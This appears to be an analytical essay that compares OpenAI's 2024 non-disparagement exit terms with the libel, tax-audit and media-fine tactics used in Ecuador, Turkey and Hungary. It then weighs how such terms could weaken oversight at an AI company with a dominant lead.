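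The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman study rulers who depend more on managing information than on terror, whom they later called "spin dictators". Among dictators who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) sets out a theory in which a small "informed elite" can see whether the ruler is competent, but the public cannot. In this theory, an incompetent ruler survives by censoring the elite or paying it to keep quiet.

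Employees of an AI company are an informed elite in much the same sense, since they know how well its safety work is going and the public does not. But all four of these accounts of modern autocracy predate the news about OpenAI's exit terms, so whether they apply to those terms still has to be tested. Varol gives a good reason to try, arguing that scholars should compare practices instead of types of regime because the same practice can appear in a democracy. That approach lets us ask whether OpenAI used a similar method without calling the company a dictatorship.

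### Ecuador: a $40 million libel judgment

In September 2010, rebellious police officers in Ecuador kept President Rafael Correa from leaving a hospital until soldiers got him out. Five people died in the unrest. The following February, Emilio Palacio, the opinion editor of the newspaper *El Universo*, called Correa "the Dictator" in a column and warned that a future president might prosecute Correa for ordering troops to fire on a hospital full of civilians.

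Correa sued for $80 million, according to Global Issues' *ECUADOR* (2011). In July 2011 a judge sentenced Palacio and three of the newspaper's directors to three years in prison. The four men had to pay Correa $30 million between them, and the newspaper had to pay another $10 million. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which later reviewed the case, recorded that the criminal fine was only $12. In a 2009 broadcast, Correa had mentioned the $14 million that *El Universo* "supposedly has". If that figure was about right, the $40 million total was nearly three times what the newspaper was worth.

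Correa had said publicly that he would drop the case if the defendants admitted lying and corrected the column. When they offered a correction at the hearing, he refused it. An appeal court upheld the judgment in September, and in February 2012 Correa granted a pardon, so nobody served the sentence or paid the damages. Similarly, Palacio had been sentenced to three years in 2010 for criticising the head of a state financial institution, who then withdrew the complaint.

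Palacio had resigned from the newspaper by the time of the pardon, and the United States granted him asylum that August. Ecuador eventually conceded to the Inter-American Court that the penalties could have intimidated the people involved even though the state never carried them out. Ecuador thereby accepted that a penalty can do harm without being enforced, which is relevant to OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

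Repairing Correa's reputation hardly required $40 million, though he may sincerely have wanted to defend his name, since Palacio had linked him to crimes against humanity. Ecuador also admitted that Correa's public statements about the case had compromised the judges' independence. The Inter-American Court annulled the conviction in 2021. Its press release, *Ecuador Is Responsible for the Violation of the Rights to Freedom* (2021), states that damages must aim to repair the plaintiff's reputation, not to silence critics of the government. According to Media Defence's *Emilio Palacio Urrutia v Ecuador*, the ruling was the court's first to mention SLAPPs, lawsuits meant to stop people from speaking on matters of public interest.

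### Turkey: tax audits of unfriendly companies

In Turkey, the government used the tax system to put pressure on the media. Most of the country's media companies belonged to larger business groups, so the government could punish a newspaper by targeting its owner.

Doğan was Turkey's largest media group. In 2009, a few months after Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan asked the public to boycott its newspapers over their critical coverage, the government imposed a $2.5 billion tax fine on the group. The government later accepted about $600 million, but Varol writes that the group still had to sell two of the country's largest newspapers and its main television station.

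The mechanism here is selective enforcement of a law that applies to everyone. Every government audits large companies, and Doğan may well have owed some tax. To show abuse, one would have to know whether inspectors were as strict with companies friendly to the government whose accounts looked similar.

A later case makes the innocent explanation harder to believe. During the summer 2013 protests, a hotel owned by the Koç Group, Turkey's largest company, sheltered people from tear gas. Erdoğan accused the group of aiding unlawful acts, and a few weeks later the finance ministry raided three of its energy companies. The ministry called the audits routine, but investors doubted this, and the group lost an estimated $930 million in market value in a day.

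Even judges who can examine the evidence may be unable to establish a motive. Russia convicted the oil executive Mikhail Khodorkovsky of tax evasion and fraud after he funded opposition parties. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights in detention, but it did not find enough evidence that the prosecution was political.

Many Turkish journalists worked for groups that relied on government contracts, and Bermeo writes that they had to choose between speaking freely and keeping their jobs. More than 80 journalists were out of work by the end of the 2013 protests. On 7 June, at the height of the unrest, six popular newspapers printed the same headline about Erdoğan's commitment to democracy. Fear is one plausible explanation, though the editors may also have had instructions.

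### Hungary: high fines and vague rules

Viktor Orbán's party won 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 with 53% of the vote, and passed new media laws the same year. A national television channel could be fined up to 200 million forints, then about $886,000, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' survey *Attacks on the Press in 2011* (2012). The maximum for a daily newspaper or a news website was 25 million forints, or $110,000.

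Hungary's prime minister appointed the head of the media authority to a nine-year term. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Media Regulation*, that person also chaired the council that regulated content, and the governing parties alone had nominated the council's other four members. The Constitutional Court struck down parts of the media law in December 2011 but left the content restrictions and high fines in place.

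The vagueness of the rules probably mattered as much as the size of the fines. Human Rights Watch interviewed Hungarian journalists and attributed self-censorship at independent outlets to unclear rules and inconsistent enforcement. Editors who don't know what is allowed will avoid even material that might be legal. The Orange Files' *Media Laws* records that Dunja Mijatović, who monitored media freedom for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), warned in May 2012 that the mere prospect of very high fines could lead to self-censorship. In Global Issues' *HUNGARY* (2011), a Hungarian journalist named Mong said that people feared for their jobs and that "the only support I got was in private".

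Media owners started adding references to the new law to their journalists' employment contracts, according to Index on Censorship. Miklós Haraszti, who had held Mijatović's post before her, called this "outsourcing media censorship to the owners". This practice is the closest of the three countries' measures to what OpenAI did, because it put pressure on each journalist through an employment contract. But unlike OpenAI, which made its own threat, the Hungarian owners were passing on one from the state.

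The Hungarian evidence is mostly interviews and warnings. It is good evidence that journalists were afraid, but it does not show how many stories they dropped.

### How OpenAI's terms compare

| Feature | Backsliding governments | OpenAI's 2024 exit terms | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Libel, tax and media laws with counterparts in democracies | A release and an equity agreement made up largely of familiar clauses | Close |
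| Ruinous cost | $40 million in Ecuador, $2.5 billion in Turkey | All of a person's vested equity, about $2 million for Daniel Kokotajlo | Close |
| Choice of whom to punish | Officials decide whom to sue or audit | Same release for departing staff, but the company decided who could sell units | Partial |
| Secrecy | Cases are public and motives are deniable | The terms themselves were secret | Weak |
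| Effect on bystanders | Others see the punishment and keep quiet | Each departing employee received the threat directly | Partial |
| Lost information | Voters learn less about their leaders | The press and public learned less, but staff could still report to agencies | Partial |

Each of OpenAI's clauses looks fairly ordinary by itself, but the harm came from combining them. Scheppele makes the same point about constitutions, in which rules that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Singapore's libel laws, for example, are similar to those of some democracies, and many countries share its rule barring bankrupts from public office. But Varol reports that between 1971 and 1993, eleven opposition leaders there declared bankruptcy after being sued, and so lost the right to hold office.

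Kokotajlo expected to lose more than twice the maximum fine for a national television channel in Hungary, and he was one person with a family. But the Hungarian regulator could fine a channel more than once, and an AI researcher who loses $2 million can find another well-paid job more easily than a newspaper can replace its capital.

Guriev and Treisman's earlier paper, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, treats censoring the elite and buying its support as substitutes, which helps to separate OpenAI's method from Anthropic's. Anthropic paid cash for silence. If a company gave 500 departing employees $50,000 each, it would spend $25 million. OpenAI threatened equity that employees had already earned, so the threat cost it nothing as long as they signed. It was therefore closer to a penalty for speaking than to a payment for silence.

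OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a standard form, so the demand was not aimed at known critics. But the company could favour or punish individuals by deciding who could take part in share sales and whose units it would buy back. It is only known to have threatened to exclude people from sales, whereas Doğan paid its fine and had to sell newspapers.

A government that wants to frighten critics benefits when everyone hears about the punishment. The head of Russia's financial surveillance unit, a KGB veteran whom Varol quotes, said that everyone knows what his agency can do to people who go too far, "and that's why they don't go too far". OpenAI could not make a public example of anyone while its terms were secret, but it did not need to, because it warned each departing employee directly.

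OpenAI's secrecy was arguably worse for the audience than Turkey's fine against the Doğan media group. Readers who knew about the fine could take it into account when the group's newspapers became more cautious. People who noticed that former OpenAI staff rarely criticised the company didn't know about the non-disparagement agreements, so they couldn't make the same allowance.

Varol argues that libel suits widen the gap between what politicians know and what voters know, so voters cannot properly reward or punish their leaders. At an AI company, directors, regulators and, less formally, the press are meant to keep leaders in check. The press lost the most information under OpenAI's release, because the release allowed reports to government agencies and did not clearly forbid former employees to speak to OpenAI's directors. Regulators probably lost some too, since officials often start asking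 questions after reading a news story, as several senators did in 2024.

None of this shows that OpenAI meant to silence critics, as Correa or Erdoğan may have. Both men publicly attacked particular newspapers before the penalties. OpenAI's standard terms have no comparable link to a particular critic. But a clause that a lawyer copied from an old document without much thought can deter people just as effectively as one written to deter them.

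### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference is that a government can use force. Correa could ask a court to imprison Palacio, who ended up living in another country. OpenAI could threaten Kokotajlo's savings but could not imprison him, and he kept working in the same field.

Employees also agree to their contracts and are paid, unlike people subject to a libel law. This objection to the comparison is strong when a company offers new money and time to see a lawyer, as Anthropic did with Neel Nanda. It is weaker for OpenAI, which offered nothing new and gave people seven days to sign.

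A worker can leave a company much more easily than a citizen can leave a country, and ordinarily that is good protection against a bad employer. It did little against OpenAI's terms because they applied when someone left, so an employee who resigned over the company's conduct faced the threat to their equity.

OpenAI's ban also bound only the people who signed it. Academics, journalists, the staff of rival companies and former employees who had refused to sign could call the company reckless without breaching it. Hungary's media laws, by contrast, covered the whole press. This is probably the most important difference for public debate in general. It matters less for facts that only insiders know, because most of the people who knew them were bound by the contracts.

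Finally, the press was free to report on OpenAI, and its reporting got results quickly. The company released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements within six days of Vox's first story. Correa's pardon came seven months after the judgment against *El Universo*, and the newspaper's journalists waited ten years for an international court to annul that judgment. Bermeo considers today's backsliding easier to reverse than the older kinds, but reversing it still takes much longer than the reversal at OpenAI did.

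In one respect, though, critics of a government have better protection, at least in the United States. By 1964, officials in the American South had filed libel suits seeking a total of $388 million from news organisations and civil rights leaders. The Supreme Court largely ended that tactic in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which requires officials to prove that whoever made a false statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. No similar ruling could have freed OpenAI's former staff, because the First Amendment can do little directly about what the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Anti-Authoritarian First Amendment and Its Limits* calls "private authoritarianism". They had to rely on contract and employment law, or on the company changing its mind.

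### If one company had a dominant lead

Several of these differences depend on competition between AI companies. Suppose one company were two years ahead of all the others.

Its researchers could still resign, but no other employer could offer them comparable work, and their shares would probably be worth far more. Someone who had $2 million at stake in 2024 might have $20 million. Their consent to the exit terms would also be less voluntary, because turning down the job would mean giving up the most advanced work in the field.

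The ban binds only people who signed the contract, but that limit could come to protect the public less. Today a researcher at a rival company may notice the same danger in a similar model and is free to describe it in general terms. If only one company had such models, a few hundred people might have nearly all the first-hand knowledge of them, and if almost all of those people had signed the contract, the ban would cover almost everyone who could inform the public.

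Pressure from staff might weaken as well. OpenAI had good reason to give way in 2024 because it needed to keep and recruit employees. A company whose AI systems did most of the research could manage without some angry employees. But a company with such a lead would also attract enormous attention from journalists and governments, which might make its leaders more careful. A free press would still be a powerful check, provided that somebody inside the company was willing to talk to reporters.

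In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines a related scenario in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence and runs it as a single project. She notes that technical staff would see signs of danger first, and that the leadership would learn of them only if someone passed them on. A company with a dominant lead would have the same problem. She also lists "internal power grabs" among the emergencies to plan for, and warns that developers could misuse a model before releasing it.

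Suppose the head of such a company secretly orders staff to train a model to obey him over the board, and four engineers know. If each has a 50% chance of telling a director, and they decide independently, the board has a 94% chance of finding out. If fear of losing their equity cuts each engineer's chance of telling to 10%, the board's chance of finding out falls to 34%.

The number of people who know matters just as much. If 40 engineers knew about the order and each had a 10% chance of reporting it, the board would have a 99% chance of hearing about it. Automation could therefore weaken oversight without any change in contracts, because a leader who can give the work to AI systems needs fewer human accomplices. This calculation assumes that the engineers decide independently, but in practice one engineer's courage may encourage the others, or their silence may persuade that engineer that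 nothing is wrong.

In a case this extreme, fear of dismissal would probably be a bigger obstacle than a ban on disparagement. The ban might not stop an engineer from telling a director, and if the order was illegal, as it might well be, whistleblower law could protect a report to the authorities. The ban would do its damage earlier, when the signs were still ambiguous. If the same leader had spent a year moving cautious people off important projects, a former employee not bound by the ban might have said publicly that they no longer trusted him, and a journalist or director might have begun to ask why.

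Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for dissent that must resolve concerns, not just record them. A representative would speak for the person who raised a concern, so that person could stay anonymous. She also suggests protecting staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The federal rule she wants to change requires a "substantial and specific danger", which is harder to show. Internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team would give leadership other sources of information. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding power over decisions such as whether to train a new model.

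These are sensible proposals, and a private company could adopt most of them without a government takeover. Anonymity would be hard to protect if only four people knew the secret, because the leader could guess who had talked. It also matters who picks the board members. Hungary's media council had broad legal authority, but the governing parties had nominated its members. If the head of a dominant AI company could pick its directors, an engineer who took the risk of reporting him to the board might find that its members were his friends.
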